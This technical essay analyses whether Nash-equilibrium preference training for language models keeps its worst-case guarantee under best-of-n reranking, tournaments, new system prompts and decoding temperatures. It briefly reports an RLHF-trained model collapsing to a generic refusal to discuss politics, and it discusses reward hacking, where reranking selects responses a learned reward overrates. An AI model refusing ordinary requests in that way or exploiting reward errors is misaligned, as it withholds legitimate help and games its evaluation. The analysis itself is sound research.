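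Fresh samples do not solve the problem if the labels discard the size of each majority. Halpern and colleagues note that many deployed systems replace each set of judgments with a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which leads to the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of head-to-head contests won. In the running example, each response wins one contest, so all three would tie if they appeared equally often. But y3 is the most common response in samples from the equilibrium, and y1 beats y3. With majority-vote labels, the average scores against the equilibrium are therefore 0.575 for y1, 0.500 for y3 and 0.425 for y2. Best-of-n then favors y1, which has the lowest worst-case win rate.

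### Where reranking can help

Responses sampled from a regularized equilibrium π_τ can differ in their win rates against it, so the scorer has real differences to rank. The formula for π_τ implies that a response's win rate against π_τ rises with the ratio π_τ(y)/μ(y), where μ is the reference policy. A reward model fitted to samples from π_τ therefore ranks responses by how much preference training raised their probability relative to μ. Reranking moves the output distribution further from μ, in the same direction as preference training.

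Best-of-n reranking helps when there is a Condorcet winner that the reference made too unlikely. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference makes the less popular response ten times as likely, greedy decoding lowered the worst-case win rate from 0.421 to 0.400. Best-of-n with a correct reward model raises it to 0.462 with four drafts and 0.498 with sixteen, because the reward model adds information about preferences that the most likely response does not reflect.

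Best-of-n reranking does harm when preferences form a cycle. In the three-response example with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the reward model ranks y3 first, then y2, then y1, and best-of-4 lowers the worst-case win rate from 0.488 to 0.41. The win rates that favor y3 are measured against the old mixture, as they are when the temperature is lowered.

Like truncation, reranking can remove bad drafts. In the earlier example with 4% garbled responses, a scorer that detects them but otherwise picks at random needs only two drafts to cut their share to 0.16% and raise the worst-case win rate from 0.470 to 0.489. Such a scorer does not change the proportions of good answers relative to each other.

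The harm from reranking also depends on what affects the scores. If scores vary with wording but have the same distribution for every underlying answer, reranking changes which wordings users see but not the proportions of the answers. The harm comes from systematic score differences between answers that the equilibrium requires the model to mix.

### Judges and knockout tournaments

Some systems compare drafts in pairs instead of giving each one a score. This avoids forcing a cyclic preference into a ranking, but the system still has to pick one draft. If there is one draft each of y1, y2 and y3, and the judge always chooses the response that most people prefer, the draft left out of the first comparison always wins. If y1 and y2 are compared first, y2 wins and then loses to y3. If y2 and y3 are compared first, the final winner is y1, and if y1 and y3 are compared first, it is y2.

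Larger tournaments with random brackets reduce the effect of any single pairing, but they still change the mixture. With drafts from the equilibrium and the same judge, the worst-case win rate is 0.491 for two drafts, 0.472 for four and 0.424 for sixteen. These losses are much smaller than those in the table above, where the scorer's ranking was fixed. However, the most likely winner keeps changing as the tournament grows. It is y1 with 16 drafts (51%), y2 with 256 (64%) and y3 with 2,048 (55%), because once a response becomes common, the response that beats it wins more often and replaces it.

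A different judge avoids this entirely. Suppose a new, randomly drawn person decides each match, so that y beats y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′). The winner of a match between two independent drafts from π is then y with probability

2 · π(y) · P(y ≻ π)

At an exact equilibrium, P(y ≻ π) is 1/2 for every response y the policy can return, so this equals π(y). The winners of the first round therefore have the same distribution as the original drafts. The same is true of every later round, so a tournament of any size preserves the equilibrium. The earlier tournaments break the guarantee because the judge rounds a 64% or 72% preference up to certainty. A language-model judge that always returns its most likely verdict does the same kind of rounding.

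In round-robin reranking, every draft is compared with every other, and the one with the highest average win rate wins. This does not preserve the equilibrium mixture, even with exact preference probabilities. In a large batch drawn from the equilibrium, all the averages are close to 1/2, so small imbalances in the batch decide the winner. If there is a little too much y3 and too little y2, y1 wins. A normal approximation for large batches gives final probabilities of 0.343, 0.343 and 0.315, with a worst-case win rate of 0.470. A system could instead solve for an equilibrium lottery over the drafts, or developers could train the policy with the reranking step in mind, which Beirami and colleagues call inference-aware alignment.

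### Near-optimal against one opponent

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method for achieving a high win rate, although earlier work had found it suboptimal for expected reward. They argue that win rate is often the more natural measure, since developers usually train and evaluate reward models on comparisons.

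Their setting has a true reward r*, and the response with the higher true reward wins each comparison. The system sees only a learned reward, whose error ε is roughly how often it disagrees with r* about which of two drafts is better. The opponent is the policy π that produces the drafts. Sriraman and Block call this the reference model, but in the present setting it would be the Nash-trained policy rather than μ. They measure how far best-of-n falls short of the win rate of any chosen benchmark policy ρ, and prove that, up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

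n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M(ρ, π), with M = n / log(1/ε)

Here E_M(ρ, π) is the sum over responses of the amount by which ρ(y) exceeds M · π(y). It is large when good responses are so rare under π that n drafts are unlikely to include one. It therefore shrinks as n grows.

The first term grows with n because of reward hacking, in which the system selects responses that the learned reward overrates. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, so the learned and true win rates can differ by at most n · ε. With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.2 for four drafts and 0.8 for sixteen. The best n balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that only samples from π and scores the drafts can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

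The assumption of a true reward rules out preference cycles. If r* decides every comparison, replacing a response with one that has a higher true reward never lowers the win rate against any opponent. A response that does better against the draft policy therefore does at least as well against every other opponent, and the response with the highest true reward can't lose to any other response. No true reward can represent the preferences in the running example, because replacing y2 with y1 helps against an opponent that always answers y3 but hurts against one that always answers y2.

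This measure of success would also be uninformative for a policy at a mixed equilibrium. No system can do better than tie with such a policy, so a system that always returned y1 would have no shortfall against any benchmark by this measure, even though its worst-case win rate is 0.283.

Sriraman and Block extend the theorem to other fixed opponents, including those in benchmarks like AlpacaEval. The extension requires that the opponent return no response more than L times as often as the draft policy does, and the reward-error term grows by a factor of L. In the running example, L = 3.5 is enough for an opponent that always answers y2. For an opponent that always returns the same long text, L is one divided by that text's probability under the draft policy. This value is usually too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

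A developer who tests against only one opponent could easily mistake the harm for an improvement. Suppose the benchmark opponent always answers y3, and the scorer ranks y1 first, y2 second and y3 last. Best-of-16 then raises the win rate against that opponent from 0.500 to 0.640 but lowers the worst-case win rate from 0.500 to 0.284.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that limits reward hacking. It draws many responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M of the batch, so no response becomes more than about M times as likely, however large the batch. With M = 2 and the same scorer, a large batch gives y1 57% of the time and y2 43%. The worst-case win rate is 0.377, which doesn't fall further with more responses but is still well below one half.

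### What experiments with SPPO suggest

Some Nash-type methods use reranking during training. One is SPPO, which has the same full name as the SPO method in the color experiment, Self-Play Preference Optimization. In SPPO, the model writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, picks a winner and a loser. Training then adjusts the policy's log-probability for each response in proportion to how far the response's estimated win rate against the current policy is from 1/2. At an unpenalized equilibrium of PairRM's preferences, every estimate would be 1/2 and the updates would stop.

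Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives extreme win rates even when two responses have nearly the same meaning. They found large preference margins even for pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.9. This is direct evidence that a practical scorer can strongly prefer one of two responses that people might consider equally good. It is not conclusive, because two texts with very similar embeddings can still differ in an important detail, such as a number or a "not".

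They tried to fix this by moving each estimated win rate toward 1/2 in proportion to the similarity of the responses, and by adding a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, the first change alone raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B model from 44.79% to 46.16%, and both together raised it to 47.46%. The first change would not fix best-of-2 reranking at deployment, because the two drafts share one similarity value. Both win rates would move toward 1/2 by the same proportion, and the same draft would still win.

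Results for ordinary SPPO can also depend on the choice of test. With GPT-4 as the judge, Chen and colleagues found that three rounds of SPPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.92% to 38.77%. But between the first and third rounds, the model's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, and from 8.01 to 7.93 on the multi-turn MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting PairRM's verdicts. The declines are weak evidence of a general problem, because they are small and a Mistral-7B model's scores on both benchmarks rose over the same rounds of SPPO.

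Before the length adjustment, the final Llama model trained with both changes won more than half of its comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo (52.19%), but this result covers only one opponent.

Reranking can also help test whether training reached the unpenalized equilibrium. Suppose an operator reranks drafts with the preference model used in training, then compares the chosen response with fresh samples from the policy. If the chosen response has a 60% win rate under that model, the policy has an exploitability gap of at least 0.1. A large gain by this measure therefore means that the trained policy was not at the equilibrium. The comparison needs fresh samples because the highest estimated win rate in a batch is partly due to luck.

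## Does the guarantee survive a new system prompt?

With a system prompt s, the model samples its response y to the user's message x from π(y | s, x) instead of π(y | x). In the theory, s and x together are just another prompt, and the guarantee covers that prompt only if training covered it.

Munos and colleagues average win rates over a fixed distribution of prompts, written ρ. In the tabular setting, the policy has separate probabilities for each prompt, and their algorithm updates each prompt's probabilities separately. The convergence bound therefore holds for every prompt that ρ can produce, however rare. A prompt that ρ never produces gets no updates, so the policy keeps its initial probabilities for that prompt.

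A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some of them changes its responses to the rest. This may improve its responses to new prompts, but no theorem guarantees that it will. At best, tests on prompts drawn from ρ can show that the network does well on average. Even if its worst-case win rate falls short of 1/2 by only 0.02 on average, that rate could be zero on up to 4% of prompts.

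### What a system prompt changes

A new system prompt can give the model a context it never saw in training, change which responses people prefer, and change the reference policy. These changes can occur together, but they affect the guarantee differently.

Suppose first that the context is new but preferences stay the same, as they might with "You are a helpful assistant." The game has not changed, so the total variation bound still applies: if π(y | x) is an exact equilibrium, the worst-case win rate falls by at most the distance d between π(y | x) and π(y | s, x). An operator with access to the model's probabilities can estimate this distance by sampling responses without the system prompt, computing the probability of the same texts with it, and averaging

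max(0, 1 − π(y | s, x)/π(y | x))

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses a related method, comparing the probabilities of a fixed set of responses before and after adding text to the prompt.

The learned preference model has a similar limitation. Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, it matches human preferences on prompts that ρ can produce. The data do not determine its outputs on other prompts.

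If the system prompt changes preferences, a model can lose its guarantee without changing its responses. In the running example, suppose an operator's system prompt specifies an audience with 23.3% type 1 people instead of 43.3%, and 38.3% of each other type. The majority for y2 over y1 shrinks from 0.717 to 0.617, and the other two majorities grow from 0.642 to 0.692. The equilibrium is now (0.383, 0.383, 0.233). A model that kept the old mixture would win only 0.450 of comparisons against an opponent that always answers y1. To keep a worst-case win rate of 0.500, it would have to move 0.2 of its probability between responses.

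A large change in the response distribution is therefore not necessarily a loss. If the system prompt changes no pairwise preference by more than δ, the worst-case win rate is at least 1/2 − d − δ. This bound is useful only for mild instructions. With "Answer in French," for example, nearly everyone who knows about the instruction might prefer a French answer they would otherwise have rejected.

People who don't know about the instruction may have other preferences. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) notes that users usually cannot see the system prompt. One of its examples is a cooking assistant whose operator has told it to provide healthy recipes. Asked what to cook, the assistant might suggest a salad. A judge who had read the instruction could prefer that answer, while the user would rather have had pasta. These two sets of preferences define different games, and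 the guarantee applies only to the game used in training.

The system prompt also changes the reference policy, because the model before preference training responds to it too. When training includes the system prompt, the regularized equilibrium reweights μ(y | s, x) instead of μ(y | x). If a system prompt changed the reference in the earlier two-response example from uniform to one that favors y2 ten to one, the worst-case win rate would fall from 0.473 to 0.421, even with the same preferences and perfect training.

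Small changes in token probabilities can compound over a long response. If a system prompt makes each of a response's 100 tokens 10% more likely under the reference, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely. At Munos and colleagues' τ of 0.008, this increase has the same effect on the response's probability as an extra 7.6 percentage points of win rate.

### A bound for shifted prompts

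Let z stand for a complete prompt, including any system prompt, and let g(z) be the model's exploitability gap on it, which is 1/2 minus its worst-case win rate. The gap lies between 0 and 1/2. The average gap in training is

G = Σ_z ρ(z) · g(z)

Users send prompts from another distribution, ρ′. If no prompt is more than C times as frequent in deployment as in training, then ρ′(z) ≤ C · ρ(z) for every z, and

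Σ_z ρ′(z) · g(z) ≤ C · Σ_z ρ(z) · g(z) = C · G

If the average gap in training is 0.02 and C = 10, the average gap in deployment is at most 0.2, so the average worst-case win rate is at least 0.3. It is exactly 0.3 if the model has a gap of 0.2 on a tenth of its training prompts and no gap on the rest, and users send only prompts from that tenth. If C is 25 or more, the bound allows a worst-case win rate of zero.

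An operator who uses one system prompt for every conversation can easily reach these values. If that system prompt appeared in 10% of training prompts, with the same mix of user messages as in deployment, C is 10. If it appeared in 4%, C is 25. If it never appeared, ρ(z) is zero for every prompt that users send, so no finite C exists and there is no bound. Strictly, this is true even if the operator changes only one word of a system prompt used in training.

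Another bound is more useful when only a small share of the traffic changes. The gap on any prompt is at most 1/2, so the average gap in deployment is at most G plus half the total variation distance between ρ and ρ′. If 10% of the probability moves to new prompts, an average gap of 0.02 can rise to at most 0.07.

Both bounds allow for changes in preferences and in the reference policy, because g(z) measures the gap in the game for the complete prompt. But they require knowing G, which means finding the best opponent for every training prompt. No one seems to have measured G for a real language model.

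Training on every system prompt in advance is unrealistic. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyzes 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and tracks how they change between releases. Most of the text in these prompts specifies how the product should operate, rather than what values the model should hold or when it should refuse. So a model trained on this year's prompts could be given different ones next year, even in the same product.

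### How system prompts change responses

Experiments have measured large effects of system prompts, but none of the studies discussed here reports testing a Nash-trained model or searches for a model's strongest opponent. These studies can show that responses changed, but not whether the worst-case win rate fell.

In the largest study, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of detail, with three wordings of each. A language-model judge sorted about 2.4 million responses into six categories without seeing the system prompts. Prompts that favored clarification raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3% under the other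 priorities to 47.4%. Prompts that favored refusal raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

A human rater agreed with only 69% of a sample of 105 labels, so the labels are unreliable. But the judge saw only the responses, so labeling errors could not have created a systematic difference between identical response distributions. The 15-point rise in clarification therefore implies that the total variation distance between responses under clarification prompts and under the other priorities was at least about 0.15, on average across requests and models. The true distance could be much larger, since the six categories don't capture most differences in content.

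Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that system prompts affected models' willingness to refuse much more than they affected how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under refusal prompts than under prompts to answer directly. An operator's prompt can therefore make a model refuse more or less often without making it better at recognizing harmful requests. The evidence is more limited for the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because this part of the study tested them on only 28 to 30 requests each.

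The way an operator supplies an instruction can also affect how much responses vary. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 responses per setting at a temperature of 2. Under one of the two conditions tested, responses varied when the context and the task came in separate prompts. When they came in a single prompt, or the context came in a file, every response was the same. If the equilibrium mixture in the running example were reduced to a single response in this way, its worst-case win rate would fall to at most 0.358, even though the system was still sampling.

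Other prompts have smaller effects and can either narrow or widen the distribution of answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted the survey questions to which a model gave only one answer across repeated samples. There were 10 such questions without a persona, and between 6 and 17 when a prompt assigned the model one of ten personas.

Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where a prompt describes the user. They asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 50 demographic groups to audiences from each of those groups. They named the audience either in the system prompt or in the user's message, then measured the range of negativity across audiences for each group described. In five of the six models, negativity varied more when the audience was in the system prompt. The largest difference in average range between the two placements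 was 0.335, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Placement may not account for the whole effect, because the system-prompt version also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity." In the other version, the user only stated the identity.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models on 100 queries with 20 system prompts and compared each layer's activations with and without the system prompt. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts substantially changed an average of 50% of layers and formatting prompts 45%, compared with 7% for safety prompts. Models with more changed layers also tended to change their output text more (rank correlation 0.76). This suggests operators should be especially careful about assuming a guarantee carries over to a new persona or format.

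Neumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, as did Usama and Chang, so their results don't show how much probability moved. A greedy answer can change completely after a tiny change in token probabilities if the two most likely tokens were nearly tied. It can also stay the same while a lot of probability moves among the other responses.

### Prompts that widen the distribution

Some prompts are designed to make responses more varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that asks, for example, for five jokes with a probability for each instead of one joke. An operator can put this request in the system prompt. In creative writing tasks, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking directly, where diversity is one minus the average embedding similarity between responses.

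Zhang and colleagues also tested Verbalized Sampling on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model at several stages of training. On a poetry task, the base model had a diversity of 45.4%. With direct prompting, diversity was 20.8% after fine-tuning on example responses and fell to 10.8% after training on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. Some of the variety that seems lost in preference training can therefore be recovered with a different prompt.

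Asking for probabilities may not be what makes the answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. With 100 answers per question from GPT-4o, adding a request for probabilities lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% on one set of simple questions. With Llama 8B, it raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%. However, human raters in Zhang and colleagues' study judged poems, stories and jokes from Verbalized Sampling to be more varied than those from asking for a list.

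More variety does not by itself restore an equilibrium. Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover the variety the model had before alignment training, whereas an equilibrium depends on preferences. In Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment, the reference model lost 94% to 99% of its comparisons with each of the 13 trained models. But Zhang and colleagues found that the basic version of Verbalized Sampling produced poems comparable in quality to those from other prompting methods, so it does not simply bring back the earlier model's weaknesses.

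The final result also depends on how the system chooses from the list. In the running example, choosing uniformly among y1, y2 and y3 lowers the worst-case win rate by only 0.025, the same as sampling at a very high temperature. The loss can be larger when there is a Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer the winner to each of four alternatives, choosing uniformly among the five gives a worst-case win rate of only 0.42.

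An operator who knew the right probabilities could put them in the system prompt, but models often fail to follow such instructions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw one answer at a time from a stated distribution. When the instructions specified A 70% of the time and B 30%, it returned A in all 200 calls. Across five target distributions, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, including examples and step-by-step reasoning, left it between 0.43 and 0.52.

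When Jang and colleagues asked the model to describe the distribution instead, the distance fell to 0.03. A program could then draw an answer from the probabilities the model wrote down. This was an easy test, because the prompt stated the distribution. In a harder test, the model had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, and its descriptions were off by an average of 0.22. An error of that size in an equilibrium mixture could lower the worst-case win rate from 0.50 to as little as 0.28.

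## At which settings are these models trained, tested and deployed?

Nash-type methods mostly learn from responses that the model itself generates, so the decoding settings used during training determine which opponent the model learns to beat. A win rate measured in testing also applies only to the decoding settings that produced the test responses.

### How four methods generate and test responses

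Three methods related to Nash-MD use different opponents. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduce online IPO, which trains a model on pairs of its own responses. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes MNPO, in which the model plays against several of its recent versions. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) train one model to write a draft and then to revise it under a second prompt.

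| Method | Training responses | Opponent | How the trained model was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG (Munos and colleagues) | One from the current policy, one from the opponent | Token-by-token mixture of the current policy and the reference | Sampled summaries, 2,000 comparisons per pair of policies, PaLM 2 Large as judge |
| Online IPO (Calandriello and colleagues) | Two from the current policy | The current policy | Sampled summaries, 2,000 prompts per comparison, PaLM 2 as judge |
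| MNPO (*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*) | Pairs from the current policy | A weighted set of recent policies | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, GPT-5-mini as judge |
| Stackelberg learning (Pásztor and colleagues) | A draft and its revision | The revising role | Comparisons by the training preference model, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval; decoder not stated |

In all four methods, the training formulas use the model's own probabilities, which means T = 1. The methods also define responses as samples drawn directly from the model. Munos and colleagues, for example, describe drawing each token from a softmax over the logits, which is again T = 1. Pásztor and colleagues do not state a sampling temperature. We cannot tell from the formulas which temperature the code used, because text-generation software usually has its own temperature setting, separate from the loss.

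Other Nash-type methods also depend on sampling from the right policy. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* classifies SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) as games against the current policy, and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) as a game against both the current policy and the reference. If SPPO samples responses from the current policy at a low temperature, for example, it estimates win rates against that low-temperature policy instead of the current policy.

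### When the pairs and the loss use different temperatures

Online IPO shows exactly what such a mismatch does. For each pair of responses, the preference model gives the probability that each one wins. Training then minimizes the average of

( log[π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ) )²

where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. Suppose that both responses come independently from some sampler ν, which may differ from π. Expanding the square and averaging over the verdicts turns the loss into

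2 · Var( log[π(y)/μ(y)] − P(y ≻ ν)/τ ) + constant

where the variance is over responses drawn from ν. It is smallest when the expression in parentheses is the same for every response, so the best policy is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ ν)/τ )

In this formula, the sampler ν replaces the opponent. If ν = π, the formula gives the regularized equilibrium, and Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's solution is that equilibrium. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* likewise calls sampling from the current policy "crucial" to the equivalence between its theoretical loss and the simpler loss it derives for training.

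Now suppose the software draws whole responses at temperature T, while the loss still uses T = 1. Write π_T for the policy sampled at that temperature, which is proportional to π(y)^(1/T). Training then comes to rest where π is the best reply to π_T, not to itself. Raising both sides of the formula to the power 1/T gives

π_T(y) ∝ μ(y)^(1/T) · exp( P(y ≻ π_T)/(τT) )

The distribution that generated the training pairs, π_T, is also a regularized equilibrium, but of a game with a sharper reference policy and a penalty of τT instead of τ. A user who samples from the model at T = 1 gets a flatter distribution, which in general is not an equilibrium of either game.

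In the running example with three responses, suppose the penalty is close to zero and the training pairs are sampled at T = 0.5. Sampling from the trained model at T = 0.5 then gives the equilibrium probabilities (0.283, 0.283, 0.433) and a worst-case win rate of 0.500. Sampling from the same model at T = 1 gives probabilities (0.309, 0.309, 0.382) and a worst-case win rate of 0.487. If the training pairs were sampled at T = 1 instead, the worst-case win rate would be 0.500 at T = 1 and 0.474 at T = 0.5.

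The loss is larger when the equilibrium is less even. In a cycle with majorities of 90%, 55% and 55%, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training on pairs from T = 0.5 and deploying at T = 1 gives a worst-case win rate of 0.446, while the reverse gives 0.458. All these figures are calculated on the assumption that training reaches its exact solution.

A mismatch does no harm if the gaps in win rate between responses are the same against every opponent. In the earlier two-response example, y1's win rate is 0.1 higher than y2's against every opponent, so training gives the same policy at any sampling temperature.

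Deployed software applies temperature to each token rather than to whole responses. Training still settles at the best reply to the sampler, but the sampler is generally no longer the equilibrium of the original game with only the reference and penalty changed. Top-p truncation can also keep a response from ever appearing in a training pair, in which case the loss does not directly constrain its probability. Users who sample without truncation can then receive such responses with probabilities that depend only on how the network happened to generalize.

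### The fixed mixture in Nash-MD-PG

Nash-MD-PG also draws its opponent's responses from a distribution other than the current policy, but by design. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, with weight β on the reference. In the convergence theorem for Nash-MD, this weight shrinks toward zero as the step size declines, but Munos and colleagues kept it fixed in their experiments.

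With a fixed weight, the trained policy is no longer the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if training comes to rest at π, the equilibrium is instead the mixture proportional to

π(y)^(1 − β) · μ(y)^β

and it belongs to a game with a penalty of τ/(1 − β). For the best model in Munos and colleagues' experiments, which used β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, this penalty is 0.0091. The result is exact for mixtures over whole responses and only approximate for the token-by-token mixtures that both groups used.

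If the reference is uniform, the trained policy π equals the equilibrium mixture sampled at a temperature of 1 − β. In the running example with a penalty close to zero, β = 0.125 lowers the worst-case win rate to 0.496, and β = 0.75 lowers it to 0.425. This loss occurs even when users receive unmodified samples from the trained model.

Setting β to zero would remove this error, because the model would then play against itself. But Munos and colleagues do not expect self-play to converge to the equilibrium, since the policy can keep circling it. In their experiments, the self-play model won 41% of comparisons with the β = 0.125 model. An algorithm whose fixed point is the equilibrium can therefore produce a worse policy than one whose fixed point is slightly off.

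### Tournaments among trained models

In their tournament of 14 policies, Munos and colleagues generated summaries by sampling, so the results apply to the trained distributions and not to greedy decoding from them.

A tournament like this can show that a policy is exploitable, but not that it is at equilibrium. If one entrant beats a policy 59% of the time, the policy's worst-case win rate is at most 0.41. But if several models in the running example all used greedy decoding and returned y3, every comparison would be a tie. The results would not reveal that each model's worst-case win rate is 0.358, because no entrant returns y1.

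Averaging over prompts can also hide a weakness. Suppose one entrant beats a model 70% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the rest, while another entrant does the opposite. Both average a 50% win rate, but an opponent that used the better entrant for each prompt would win 70% of comparisons against the model.

The results also depend on how the models are scored. Munos and colleagues ran a second tournament with the payoff from the training game, which combines the smaller preference model used in training with the penalty for distance from the reference model. The self-play model scored 0.741 against the RLHF model in that tournament, but it won 48.9% of comparisons when PaLM 2 Large was the judge and there was no penalty. Either the change of judge or the penalty could account for the difference.

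Calandriello and colleagues ran a similar tournament with a 770-million-parameter model. They trained the model three times with each method and compared every run of one method with every run of another. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with DPO, 62% with Nash-MD-PG, and 51.5% with IPO-MD, a variant that draws its training pairs from the same kind of mixture as Nash-MD-PG. They conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods.

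That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The two methods beat the other entrants in the tournament, but the tournament did not include a search for an opponent that beats them. Calandriello and colleagues also chose each method's settings and checkpoint by its win rate against a single RLHF model, which favors choices that do well against that model.

Tuning may explain why Nash-MD-PG did worse here than in the earlier tournament. Munos and colleagues point out that they used the same settings for all their NLHF methods, whereas Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately.

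Pásztor and colleagues happened to find an opponent that beats a Nash-trained model. They built a preference model from five reward models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with lower scores preferred on the last two. The preference for one response over another is the share of the five reward models that favor the first. These preferences cycled among 20 sampled responses on 57% of validation prompts, although a cycle does not rule out a Condorcet winner.

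They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with Nash-MD-PG and with their own method. The two models' first responses were nearly tied, but their model's revised responses won 59.4% of comparisons with the Nash-MD-PG model's responses. The revisions are based on their own model's draft, not on the Nash-MD-PG response, so the revising role is an ordinary opponent in the Nash game. The Nash-MD-PG model's average worst-case win rate, under the preference model used to train it, was therefore at most about 41%.

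The choice of β may explain part of this gap. Pásztor and colleagues picked β = 0.75 for the Nash-MD-PG model because that value did best against the original Qwen model. In the tournament by Munos and colleagues, the β = 0.75 model lost 76% of comparisons with the β = 0.125 model. Selecting settings by win rate against the starting model can favor a policy that beats that model often but is easier for other policies to beat.

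At larger model sizes, the revised responses had much less of an advantage over Nash-MD-PG. They won 51.1% of comparisons when both methods started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. The larger Nash-MD-PG models may be closer to equilibrium, or they may have weaknesses that this opponent doesn't exploit.

### Benchmarks with a fixed opponent

Public benchmarks test even less of the guarantee than tournaments do. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent, and MT-Bench scores each model out of ten without an opponent. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* used both benchmarks and Arena-Hard to test several methods on Gemma-2-9B.

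| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

SPPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by almost six points but lowered it slightly on Arena-Hard. MNPO scored highest on all three benchmarks, but its lead over INPO on AlpacaEval was only 1.2 points. If each of the 805 comparisons counted as a win or a loss, each model's result would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Its 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is better evidence that MNPO is an improvement.

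*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* attributes the gains partly to the method's ability to handle non-transitive preferences, but this experiment could not test that ability. The training preferences for this version of MNPO came from ArmoRM, a reward model, so they could not form a cycle. Apart from ties, every prompt therefore had a Condorcet winner, so greedy decoding would not weaken the guarantee of an exact unpenalized equilibrium.

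The convergence theorem for MNPO does not cover this experiment either. It applies to the average of the policies from all training iterations, with an error bound proportional to 1/√T, where T here is the number of iterations. Even if the constant of proportionality were 1, the bound after the experiment's three iterations would be 0.58, which is uninformative because no policy's exploitability gap can exceed 0.5.

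Benchmark results can also depend on how the tester prompts the model. Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to produce both first responses and revised ones. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.0% for the first responses and 44.6% for the revised ones. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 61.9% after revision.

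### From the test to the user

The tournament results of Munos and colleagues apply most directly to users who receive unmodified samples from the trained policy. An operator who lowers the temperature or truncates the distribution deploys a sampler that the tournament did not include. Karan and Du's AlpacaEval results suggest that such changes can raise or lower the win rate, but none of their models was Nash-trained. An experiment on Nash-trained models would need to vary the temperature used to sample training pairs separately from the temperature used in testing, since a mismatch in either direction can lower the worst-case win rate.

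The decoder also affects users who ask for another response. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally large groups of people whose rankings of three responses form a cycle, so the equilibrium returns each response a third of the time. Someone who keeps sampling has a 56% chance of seeing their favorite within two tries and a 70% chance within three. Greedy decoding gives the same response on every try, so two thirds of these people would never see their favorite.

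Decoding settings have less effect on a model whose training has already removed most of its variety. Pásztor and colleagues also trained a model with RLOO, a form of RLHF, and found that it collapsed to a generic refusal to discuss politics, so lowering its temperature would change almost nothing. The Nash-MD-PG model kept more useful variety. When the best of five responses was used for each model instead of a single response, its average preference score against the original Qwen model stayed at about 72%, while RLOO's fell from 59% to 34%.

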